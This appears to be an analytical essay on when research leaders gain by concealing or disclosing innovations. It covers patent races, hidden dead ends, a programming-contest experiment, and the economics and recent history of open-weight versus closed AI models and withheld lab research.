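To continue the example, suppose that a firm doing research finds the new technology at a rate of 3.5 a year. The follower expects the leader to patent any discovery immediately, so it takes silence to mean that the leader has found nothing, and goes on with its research. The leader's payoffs from the two choices are:

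| Prize | Patent and license | Conceal, if prior-use rights always succeed | Conceal, if there are no prior-use rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| 150 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 82.4 |

With secure prior-use rights, the leader prefers to conceal once the prize exceeds 115. Part of the licence fee reflects the running costs that the firms save by finishing sooner, and these savings don't grow with the prize. When the prize rises from 100 to 150, the fee rises by 48%, while the value of an even race with the new technology rises by 53%. A larger prize therefore makes licensing less attractive relative to concealment. The leader prefers to patent, however large the prize, if it has no prior-use rights or if a prior-use claim would succeed less than about 86% of the time.

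The leader gains very little by concealing in this example, at most about 2% even for an enormous prize. But the comparison favours licensing, because it assumes the leader can charge the highest fee the follower would accept. If the firms instead split the gain from a licence equally, the leader would earn only 64.2 when the prize is 100, and would prefer to conceal at that prize too.

The example shows only that a leader would break away from an arrangement in which both firms patent at once. For some other success rates, Kim and Poggi prove that there is an equilibrium in which both firms always conceal, if the prize is large enough and prior-use rights are strong enough. The race then takes longer on average, because neither firm benefits from the other's discovery and each may waste time duplicating it. They also suggest testing the theory by comparing industries. Manufacturers can prove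 prior use with prototypes and production records, while software and biotechnology firms often find it harder, so concealment should be more common in manufacturing, other things being equal.

### Why most patent applicants accept early publication

These models suggest that leaders have good reasons to hide valuable knowledge, yet most American patent applicants who can refuse early publication accept it. Applicants can refuse publication at 18 months only if they seek no foreign patents. Patent office records show that about half of successful applications from late November 2000, when this rule took effect, to the end of 2005 had no foreign counterpart. About 85% of the applicants in that group accepted early publication. Small American inventors refused about as often as large American companies (16.9% and 16.4%).

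Applicants seldom hid the most influential inventions. Among patents filed in 2001, those that stayed secret until they were granted averaged 7.8 citations from later patents within ten years, compared with 11.0 for the American-only patents published early. Of the 198 patents by small American inventors that ranked in the top 1% by citations, only one had stayed secret.

Large American companies paid to keep 86% of their secret patents in force after seven and a half years, compared with 76% of their American-only patents published early. Small inventors renewed 62% of their secret patents and 66% of the published ones. Large companies may therefore have kept some of their more profitable inventions secret for longer, even if other inventors did not build on them as much.

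Applicants may also have accepted publication because it was the default. But refusing required only a short extra form, and patent attorneys or agents, who know the rules, handled most applications. The share of applicants who refused fell over time, even though the patent office made the option more prominent on its forms.

Patent protection explains much of this willingness to publish. These inventors had already decided to apply for a patent, so the records exclude everyone who chose lasting secrecy, including any leaders with inventions in the largest group Anton and Yao describe. A successful applicant would eventually have to publish anyway. In 2001 the office took about 38 months on average to grant a patent, so accepting early publication usually meant giving up about 20 months of secrecy.

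Publication also benefited applicants by creating prior art against rivals and letting those who obtained a patent claim royalties for use of the invention from the publication date. In the licensing example, this kind of protection lets a leader earn 65 from disclosure instead of 47.5. A leader that publishes an unpatented intermediate result has no claim to royalties from rivals who use it.

Some applicants published and never received a patent. Of the 514,397 applications from the same period that applicants later abandoned, 56.6% had accepted early publication without seeking foreign protection, and only 9.3% had asked for secrecy. But the applicants made that choice when they filed, while they could still hope for a patent.

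## Disclosure that changes what rivals work on

A leader's disclosures can affect what a follower works on and when it starts, even if the follower stays in the race. In Kim and Poggi's model, a follower that learns of a discovery gives up its own search for it and uses an older technology. A leader can also gain if the follower puts off its research and waits to copy the leader, or spends time on an approach that doesn't work.

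### Persuading a rival to wait

Finishing dates are random in Loury's model, but Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky (2012), in *Some like it free*, assume that a firm chooses its date and pays more for an earlier one. Speed is expensive because research effort has diminishing returns. To make progress twice as fast, a firm in the model must spend four times as much per month, so halving the development time doubles the total cost, even before discounting. They illustrate this with Intel's 386 processor, which they say took 48 months and $200 million to develop. They estimate that finishing two weeks (about 1%) earlier would have cost another $8.6 million (about 4%).

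If a project requires an amount of work *Z*, finishing it in time *T* costs

*r*·*Z*²/(*e*^(*rT*) − 1)

where *r* is the discount rate. With *Z* = 9.5 and *r* = 0.1, finishing in 20 years costs 1.4, finishing in ten costs 5.3, and finishing in five costs 13.9.

The follower can develop the technology in parallel with the leader, or wait until the leader has finished and then imitate it. If it waits, it can skip a share *s* of the work, which is the spillover. In their numerical example, a firm earns 4 a year if only it has the technology, 3 if both firms have it, 2 if neither does, and 1.9 if only its rival does. The technology has a complexity of *K* = 19, which the firms' capabilities cut to 9.5 units of work each. The model's formulas then give these results, if time is in years:

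| | Parallel development | Follower waits, *s* = 0 | Follower waits, *s* = 0.1 | Follower waits, *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes after | 11.1 years | 11.7 years | 12.2 years | 13.6 years |
| Follower finishes after | 23.6 years | 35.3 years | 29.1 years | 23.6 years |
| Leader's development cost | 4.41 | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.12 |
| Leader's profit (present value) | 21.21 | 21.85 | 21.58 | 21.08 |
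| Follower's profit (present value) | 19.77 | 19.72 | 19.82 | 20.12 |

The leader would profit most if the follower waited and learned nothing, but a follower that expects to learn nothing does better by developing in parallel. If the leader commits to a spillover of 0.1, the follower prefers to wait, and the leader's profit rises from 21.21 to 21.58. Most of this gain comes from the follower arriving later. The leader also has less reason to hurry, because finishing early now lets the follower start copying sooner. It can therefore develop more slowly and cheaply, but this adds only about 0.03.

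The leader does best by promising the smallest spillover that makes the follower wait, which is about 0.06 here. If making the follower wait took a spillover of more than about 0.24, the leader would do better to promise nothing and face a rival working in parallel.

Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky prove that the leader always reaches the market sooner under parallel development than under imitation. Its lead over the follower lasts longer under imitation only if the spillover is below a threshold, about 0.21 in this example. They also prove that the leader gains by committing to a positive spillover (*s* > 0) only at some values of its own and the follower's revenues, and that such values exist for any given discount rate, complexity, capabilities and revenues when the firms are level. They do not establish how often real markets have such values.

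The promise has to be binding. Once the follower has waited, the leader's profit is highest at *s* = 0, so the leader would like to break the promise. In the example with *s* = 0.1, the follower would then need 23.6 years to copy the technology instead of 16.9, and the leader would gain another 0.27. A follower that expects this will not wait. The follower is waiting for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so publishing current results doesn't solve the problem. The leader needs something like a licence agreement signed in advance, or a reputation for publishing that it would not want to lose.

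The follower may also want to limit what it can copy. In this example, if the follower could copy everything at once, the leader would lose its advantage the day it finished developing the technology, so it would take about 30 years to finish. The follower does best with a spillover of about 0.8.

### Intel and AMD

Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky say that Intel, for example, reduced its profits when it stopped sharing its processor designs. While Intel shared them, its smaller competitor AMD waited and copied them. After Intel stopped, AMD began developing its own processors in parallel.

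The history fits the first part of this account better than the second. *How Intel Got Big* (Halfhill, 2009) confirms that AMD did little original design work while it could manufacture Intel's chips, and had to learn to design its own after Intel refused to license the 386. But Intel had licensed the chip in the first IBM PC to other manufacturers because IBM insisted on it to secure its supply and keep prices low, not because Intel wanted to slow AMD down. Those manufacturers paid royalties. According to Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps*, Intel and AMD also earned points for each product they licensed to each other, which they could exchange for new technology.

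Intel did well after it stopped sharing. It had sold 30% of the 8088 chips used in early PCs and 65% of the next generation, the 286, but it had the whole market for the 386. It lost $173 million in 1986 and made $248 million in 1987. AMD did not ship a copy of the 386 until 1991, six years after Intel introduced it, and it took about 15 years to match Intel's designs.

Parallel development did eventually hurt Intel. In the 2000s AMD designed a 64-bit extension of Intel's architecture, and Intel had to adopt it. If Intel had kept licensing its designs, AMD might never have learned how to do this. But Intel would have had to share the profits from the 386 to avoid that loss, and at a discount rate of 10%, a loss 15 years away counts for less than a quarter of its size. Halfhill also puts the cost of developing the 386 at just over $100 million, about half the figure Pacheco-de-Almeida and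 Zemsky use, although speeding up its development would have been expensive either way.

### Leaving rivals in dead ends

A leader can also delay a follower by keeping quiet about research that failed. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may lead to a large prize or be a dead end. A second line offers a smaller but certain prize. Successes are public, but a firm that finds a dead end can switch to the second line without its rival noticing.

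In a 2013 working-paper version, Akcigit and Liu chose numbers to resemble drug research. The risky drug has a 17% chance of existing and would be worth $1.4 billion. The safe one is worth $87 million, or $24 million after expected research costs. The stronger firm gets a result every 15 months on average and the weaker one every 38 months.

If the weaker firm finds that the risky line is a dead end and reveals this, both firms race for the safe drug, and the weaker firm can expect to earn about $6.6 million. If it stays silent while its rival is still on the risky line, it can expect about $11.1 million, because it works on the safe drug alone until the rival finds the dead end too. The firms therefore hide their dead ends, and each spends an average of 10 to 11 months on research that its rival already knows is useless. They spend $499 million for each risky drug they discover, compared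 with $382 million if they shared their findings.

When firms hide dead ends, their silence also discourages rivals. After 36 months without news, the weaker firm abandons the risky line because it suspects that its faster rival has already found a dead end. It leaves even if the rival has found nothing, and the rival can then pursue the larger prize alone. A leader that shared its failures would lose this advantage, because the weaker firm could infer from its silence that the line was still open.

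### When revealing a failure could help

In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm gains by hiding a dead end only because the firms also compete on the second line. If that line is worthless, secrecy gains the firm nothing. The same should be true if the leader has already patented the second line, because a follower that leaves the dead end then has nothing left to compete for. A small reward, such as credit for a scientific paper, could then be enough to make the leader publish. But if the second line is worth anything and still open, a firm strictly prefers secrecy unless somebody pays it to reveal the failure.

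Akcigit and Liu design such a payment. A neutral third party holds deposits from both firms, and the first to prove that it has found a dead end receives a payment from the other. If the safe drug were worth $10 million after costs, payments of $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger would be enough to make both report their failures immediately. Together, the firms would be better off by about $22 million. The leader benefits from agreeing in advance to exchange reports of failures, though it would still rather hide its own if it could keep seeing its rival's.

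A leader may also gain from revealing a failure if rivals draw too broad a conclusion from it. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) cites evidence from Krieger (2021) that drug companies are more likely to drop a project when a competitor using similar technology drops out, even though they then face less competition. Suppose a leader has tested two versions of a method, and only one has failed. It could truthfully publish the failure and keep the promising version secret, hoping that rivals abandon both. Krieger's finding suggests that some rivals would respond this way, although the companies in that study were reacting to competitors that had given up their own projects, not to competitors trying to mislead them.

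### How hidden failures delay a rival

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' own model, firms race to invest first in a project that may be worthless. While they wait, each may receive private evidence that the project will fail. If nobody has invested yet, a firm must therefore consider that a rival may have quietly given up. Being first is then partly a bad sign, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

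In one of their numerical examples, the project has a 50% chance of success, costs 0.7 and pays 1 to the first investor if it succeeds. If bad news always becomes public, both firms are willing to invest after 0.53 units of time without bad news. If all bad news stays private, neither will invest before 1.06, because each firm sees only its own evidence and has to watch it for longer.

Secrecy doesn't help two equally secretive firms, since competition eliminates their profits whatever the disclosure rules. But a firm known to disclose less than its rival has an advantage, because it learns from the rival's failures while the rival learns little from its silence and has to wait. If one firm discloses all its failures and the other none, the formulas give the secretive firm an expected profit of about 0.09 and the open firm nothing (leaving out discounting and any reward for disclosure). A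 leader that wants to delay a follower's investment should therefore keep its negative results private and make sure the follower knows this.

### An experiment on early disclosure

These models assume that firms respond to disclosure as theory predicts. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested how access to other people's unfinished work changes what researchers try. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, to write an algorithm for a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School. The entrants had two weeks, and an automated system scored each submission for speed and accuracy.

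Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the entrants into three groups of similar skill. Under final disclosure, everyone could see the scores, but nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. Under intermediate disclosure, the website published every submission's code immediately. A mixed group worked under final disclosure for a week and then under intermediate disclosure. Each group competed for $1,000 a week. Under intermediate disclosure, half the prize went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

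| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Highest score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Entrants who could see others' code used it heavily. Of the 33 who submitted something under intermediate disclosure, 30 had looked at other people's solutions. They viewed 34 solutions on average, most often the earliest and highest-scoring ones. Their scores then rose together, close to the best score so far, while scores under final disclosure rose and fell independently.

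Boudreau and Lakhani had experts classify each submission by which of ten techniques it combined. The drop from 27 approaches to 19 is weak evidence of a narrower search, because there were also far fewer submissions. Stronger evidence is that submissions were concentrated on fewer approaches under intermediate disclosure, with a standard concentration index of 0.149, compared with 0.099 under final disclosure. Every submission under intermediate disclosure also used an approach whose best score was above the median for the whole experiment, so the entrants were converging on approaches that worked.

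Fewer people took part under intermediate disclosure, and those who did reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 under final disclosure. A leader might hope to discourage competitors in the same way, but the drop may have occurred because intermediate disclosure halved the prizes for the best solutions, or because people could copy instead of starting from scratch. More than 40 people looked at the published code and never submitted anything. Some may have concluded that they couldn't win, but others may only have been curious.

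Early disclosure drew people toward existing approaches and made many of them better competitors, which is bad for such a leader. The best solution scored 100 under intermediate disclosure and 71 under final disclosure. A quarter of final scores were at least 38 under intermediate disclosure, compared with at least 24 under final disclosure.

Each rule was tested on only one group, so a single good early idea could have produced much of the difference, although the mixed group's results mostly fell in between. The experiment provides good evidence that people follow published work, but because the rules forced everyone to disclose, it didn't test whether a leader can profit by choosing what others follow.

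### Whether a leader can aim the effect

A follower that knows the leader wants to misdirect it has reason to ignore what the leader says. Bobtcheff and colleagues argue that competitors would learn nothing from unverifiable claims of failure, because every firm would make such claims if they discouraged competitors. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 50% chance that a line of research is a dead end. Even if it thinks that only four in ten leaders would falsely claim failure, an announcement of failure raises its estimate to just 71%.

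Data from the failed experiments would make a leader's claim of failure more convincing, and Akcigit and Liu assume that firms can prove their failures this way. That assumption is reasonable for a toxic drug compound, but harder to justify for a method that might have worked in more skilled hands. Rivals can check that a published method works by using it, but they can't easily tell whether the leader tried hard enough to make a failed one work.

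Researchers can hide what they are working on more easily than they can send rivals in a false direction. Akcigit and Liu write that the mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret, publishing one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. This kept them from learning which problem he was working on without drawing them into a dead end. The papers were genuine, so nobody who relied on them would have been misled about the mathematics.

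Publishing a method that works avoids the problem of credibility but gives the follower real help. In the two-stage race from the first section, a follower that copies the leader's route has a (1 + *s*)/4 chance of winning, where *s* is now the chance that the publication lets it complete the first stage at once. The leader gains from drawing the follower onto this route only if the follower would have had a better chance on its own route. That chance must be above 31% if the leader publishes a few hints (*s* = 0.25), and above 50% if it publishes a full technical paper (*s* = 1). A leader whose rival has a better than even chance of winning has little or no lead, so publishing a full paper to steer the rival makes sense only when the rival's separate approach is a serious threat.

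The follower can do the same calculation. In a race for a fixed prize, whatever raises the leader's chance of winning lowers the follower's, so a follower that understands the odds will change course only if doing so saves it money. For example, if the prize is 100 and the follower has a 30% chance of winning on its own route at a cost of 20, its expected profit is 10. If the leader's publication gives it a route with a 25% chance at a cost of 10, its expected profit on that route is 15. The follower switches, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 70% to 75%.

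A leader's ability to steer an informed rival therefore depends on giving it a cheaper way to compete. In Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky's model, the leader can do this because the follower still earns a good income as an imitator. The method is much less promising when the winner takes everything, since a follower that waits for the leader to finish would receive nothing.

A leader gains more from publishing if it keeps an advantage on the route it wants others to follow, such as a patent they must license or experience they can't quickly acquire. Developers of open AI models that others build on may have such an advantage. Without one, a leader that publishes gives up part of its lead in exchange for a lower risk that a rival working independently finds something better.

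## Open release to win users

In the models so far, a leader gains from publishing mostly because its rivals stop, slow down or change course. It can also gain when other people use what it publishes, because they may improve the technology, make it a standard or buy something else the leader sells. In exchange, the leader gives up some or all of its exclusivity.

### When the loser benefits too

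The first section's condition for publishing assumes that the loser of a race earns nothing. *Strategic Spillovers in Patent Races* (De Fraja, 1993) drops that assumption. According to the summary in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003), firms in a patent race may disclose voluntarily if the loser also benefits from the innovation, because a firm can be better off coming second soon than coming first late.

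Suppose that each stage of the two-stage race takes each firm two years on average. If the leader publishes its first-stage solution, its chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%, but the expected time until somebody finishes falls from 18 months to 12. Let *W* be what the winner receives when the race ends, *L* what the loser receives at the same moment, *λ* each firm's success rate and *r* the discount rate. Leaving out running costs, publishing pays if

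*L*/*W* > *λ*/(*λ* + *r*)

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the loser must receive at least 83% as much as the winner. If each stage took ten years, 50% would be enough. The argument therefore works best for slow research whose benefits the competitors largely share.

### Letting others improve an innovation

Harhoff and colleagues studied firms that develop something for their own use, such as a production process, and then give it away. In their model, a manufacturer can improve the published innovation and sell the improved version to both the leader and its rival.

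Let *δ* be the leader's profit from keeping the innovation secret, *μ* the proportion by which the manufacturer improves it, and *c* the cost of adopting the improved version. The rival gets only a share *γ* of the benefit, because the innovation suits the leader's own operations best. Competition costs the leader a share *α* of whatever the rival gains. Revealing pays if

*μδ* − *c* > *αγ*(1 + *μ*)*δ*

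The left side is the value of the improvement minus the cost of adopting it. The right side is what the leader loses because its rival has the improved version too. The rival must also want to buy the improved version (*γμδ* > *c*), since the manufacturer won't develop it for one customer. If *δ* is 100 and *c* is 25, the results are:

| Improvement (*μ*) | Rival's share of the benefit (*γ*) | Strength of competition (*α*) | Leader's profit from secrecy | Leader's profit from revealing |
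|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 100 | 125 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 100 | 75 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 200% | 50% | 1 | 100 | 125 |

A leader can profit from revealing an innovation even if it loses one unit for every unit its rival gains, as long as others improve the innovation enough. The decision to reveal is easy when users don't compete at all. In one study that Harhoff and colleagues cite, 26% of the Australian libraries using computerised catalogues had modified the software, and they shared their changes freely with one another and with suppliers.

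IBM was the first company to make computer chips with copper connections instead of aluminium ones, and it faced competitors. It needed new production equipment, but suppliers would only build equipment they could sell to the whole industry. After a delay, IBM began to share parts of its process with suppliers and rivals. According to a study that Harhoff and colleagues quote, sharing was feasible only once IBM was established as the leader, because another firm might otherwise have used the knowledge to reach the market first.

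Secrecy may also be worth less than it seems, because it rarely lasts. Harhoff and colleagues cite a 1985 survey of 100 American firms in which Mansfield found that detailed information about a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. A firm that reveals an innovation may therefore give up only about a year of secrecy.

### Competing to set the standard

If both firms have developed their own versions of the innovation, each may reveal its version to stop the other's from becoming the standard. Suppose *δ* is 100, *μ* is 100%, *c* is 25, and *γ* and *α* are both 0.8. If neither firm reveals its version, each earns 20. If only one does, the manufacturer builds on that firm's version, so it earns 47 and its rival loses 25. If both reveal, and the manufacturer's product gives each firm 90% of the full benefit, each earns 11.

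Each firm does better by revealing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither revealed. So widespread openness in an industry is not evidence that the firms profit from it overall.

### Choosing a price and a level of openness

A company that sells access to an AI model can choose both its price and how much to publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; current version November 2026) models these choices over two periods. In the first period, an incumbent is the only supplier. A deployer, which builds an application on the model, pays the incumbent a high or low fee per unit of use. The incumbent also chooses an openness level *η*, which covers documentation, tools, access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and licence terms. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer builds a better application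 and people use it more.

In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at the low fee. The incumbent's publications also make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt. But the deployer has learned from experience how to adapt the incumbent's model, and it cannot transfer this knowledge to the entrant's. Xu and colleagues call this effect a data flywheel. The learning makes the deployer more efficient but doesn't improve the underlying model.

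If *Q* is first-period use and *k* is the strength of this learning, the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

*kQ* ≥ *η*

This leaves the incumbent with three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call harvest, defend and dominate. Under harvest, it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. Under defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the deployer. Under dominate, it charges the low fee. The deployer then uses the model more and learns more, so the incumbent can be more open without losing the deployer.

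In their main numerical example, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the highest possible openness is 1.5. Their formulas give these results as learning becomes stronger:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Second-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 (entrant's model) | 7.81 |
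| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 7.92 |
| 0.23 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 7.89 | 8.33 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | 12.86 | 9.00 |

When *k* is 0.10, the incumbent could keep the deployer at the high fee only by cutting openness to 0.14. Its first-period revenue would fall from 7.81 to 3.57, and the second period would bring in only 3.21, so the incumbent does better by letting the deployer go. When *k* passes about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32. Openness then rises slowly to 0.42 until *k* reaches about 0.24, when the incumbent switches to the low fee and openness jumps to 1.14.

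A stronger data effect therefore makes the leader less open at first and more open later. The leader may also gain very little by restricting openness. At a *k* of 0.20, it earns 7.92 under defend, compared with the 7.81 it would earn with full openness.

The economic model assumes that the competing AI models are about equally capable and that the incumbent can still charge for its service after opening its model completely. The second assumption fails if the licence lets any cloud company run the model, because others could then undercut the incumbent's fee. In that case, full openness would be less attractive to the incumbent than the example suggests.

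### What happens when governments intervene

Xu and colleagues also consider a rule that requires full openness. The incumbent then cannot keep the deployer, so it always charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. The rule has good effects overall if the incumbent was previously restricting openness. When *k* is 0.20, total welfare (the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users) rises from about 56 to 154, and the incumbent loses only about 1% of its profit.

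The rule can do harm if the incumbent was charging a low fee to build up use. When *k* is 0.26, the rule cuts first-period use from 5.42 to 3.13, raises second-period use only from 13.55 to 14.06, and lowers welfare by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, but in this example it occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range they study. It can disappear if the deployer can use some of its experience with other models.

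A subsidy for using AI models can also backfire. In a second example, where the low fee is 0.8, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit makes some incumbents switch from the low fee to the high one. The deployer's net cost rises from 0.8 to 2.0 per unit, and the incumbent becomes less open. This too happens only in a narrow range, when *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187. Both results show that a company may change its price in response to a policy, but they don't show that the harm is likely.

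### Why stronger models tend to be closed

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the quality of the underlying model vary, whereas Xu and colleagues hold it fixed. It also treats openness as a matter of degree, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). A developer chooses how open to make a model, and a specialist company then adapts it. More openness lets the specialist improve the model more cheaply. But the developer gives up revenue from selling access, gains only some reputation in return, and pays release costs that rise with the model's performance.

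Suppose that the developer's share of revenue from a closed model is half, and that the reputation from a fully open one is worth a tenth of the revenue. If *o* is openness, *q*₀ the original performance and *q*₁ the performance after the specialist's work, the developer's payoff is

[0.1*o* + 0.5(1 − *o*)]·*q*₁ − *q*₀·*o*

minus a small cost for running the model. Now suppose a regulator charges a penalty of 0.02 to developers whose openness is below 0.3.

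| Original performance | Payoff if closed, before any penalty | Payoff at openness 0.3 | Choice without the rule | Choice with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.040 | Opens to about 0.5 | No change |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.043 | Stays closed | Opens to 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.109 | Stays closed | Stays closed and pays |

The developer of the weakest model needs the specialist's help to make it worth selling, while the developer of the strongest can sell its model as it is. The rule changes only the middle case, where the specialist's payoff almost doubles, from 0.050 to 0.096, and this gain exceeds the developer's loss. Qiu and colleagues find that both can gain if the rule also changes how they divide the revenue. For stronger models, an effective rule only moves money from the developer to the specialist, and an ineffective one imposes a cost without making anything more open.

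The definition of openness matters as much as the penalty. If the regulator demanded full openness, the developer in the middle case would lose money by complying, and a penalty above about 0.049 would make it withdraw the model. Real definitions vary widely. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties but excludes any that the developer charges for, while Singapore's framework calls for enough code and data to retrain the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

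### Who releases open-weight models

Most releases in 2025 and 2026 fit the prediction that developers of the strongest models keep them closed. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models openly in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed. Qiu and colleagues note that Google likewise releases less capable open models alongside its best closed ones.

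Several other companies changed their policies in 2026, according to *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business news site Yicai. In August, Alibaba released the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier for the first time, on the same day DeepSeek launched the final version of its open V4 Pro. Elon Musk's xAI had opened older models, including Grok-1 and Grok-2.5, but did not plan to open Grok 4.6 at launch. By late November, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes as the world's largest open model.

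Meta reversed its policy on open release twice. It released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and a paid interface. In August it released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Neither economic model obviously explains two reversals in such a short time, unless Meta's view of its competitive position changed as quickly.

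### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since the best closed model reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

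The gap is larger in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because some developers tune their models to tests they can see. All of these estimates leave out the leading companies' unreleased models, so they understate the leaders' advantage.

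By these measures, a leader that published the weights of its best model would save followers several months of catching up. It would lose much less by publishing an older model that open competitors have already matched. This could explain why OpenAI and xAI release weaker or older models but not their best. The reasoning resembles Mansfield's point that secrecy is worth less when it will soon end anyway.

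### What the developers gain

A follower loses less by releasing its model openly, since customers who want the best model will buy a closed one. It can still earn money from products that people use alongside the open model. Alibaba, the main real-world example used by Xu and colleagues, charges companies to run its Qwen models on its cloud service. Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new open-model repositories in 2026, more than any other organisation, according to a summary of data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). They optimised many of these models for their own chips, so wider use of the models should help them sell more chips.

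Open release can also reduce the leader's prize. DeepSeek V4 Pro's output cost customers less than a seventh as much as output from the closed Grok 4.6, and 吕 argues that such competition lowers closed companies' profits and leaves them less money to train new models. This resembles defensive publishing by a follower that cannot win a patent but can keep the leader from monopolizing the market. Open release may help the follower even if the model earns little.

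The developers' public arguments are mostly about benefits to others. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that US restrictions on data and training put American AI companies at a disadvantage, and that banning foreign open models would not solve this. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. These statements may be sincere, but they don't show how much the companies expect to earn from releasing models openly.

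Adoption figures are a better guide, though an incomplete one. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year. Developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen by August 2026. But downloads are free, and among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads. Those with over 100 billion, which include the flagship models that cost the most to develop, account for only 1%. However, a company that uses a flagship model heavily may need to download it only once.

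The figures also don't show whether users become attached to a model. Under the dominate strategy, openness benefits the developer through that attachment. Xu and colleagues suggest testing for it by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then measuring how much work they need to adapt that model and a competing one to new tasks. If the experience helped equally with both, winning users early would do little to protect the developer from a later rival.

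## Which assumptions hold among frontier AI companies

Most of the economic models so far describe firms that compete for a patent or sell a manufactured product. Frontier AI companies work differently. They were once much more open, but they now publish a great deal about what their AI models can do and very little about how they made them.

### From open papers to selective reports

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in enough detail for others to build their own. OpenAI used it for its GPT models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size and design and listed the main sources of its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

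Google also became more guarded about publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, and one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. On many tests, open-weight models now match the best closed models after about four months, so a paper delayed by six months may contain little that rivals haven't already worked out.

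Companies published more in 2026, but mostly about results. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers in which an AI model had solved open problems in mathematics and computer science. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. Later that month, Самойлова (2026) noted in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that OpenAI had not released the model itself. The papers explain the mathematics in full, but a rival can't learn from them how to train a model that produces such proofs.

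### Commercial and safety reasons for withholding

Economic models of disclosure mostly deal with commercial motives, but an AI company may also withhold a result because someone could misuse it. The results a company withholds can help show which motive matters more.

Some of the research DeepMind reportedly withheld was not dangerous. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including unflattering comparisons of its Gemini models. Safety concerns can't explain hiding such comparisons. DeepMind also reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to interpret because a delay could give OpenAI time to fix them. All these accounts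 rely on one newspaper's interviews, so they don't show how often DeepMind made such decisions.

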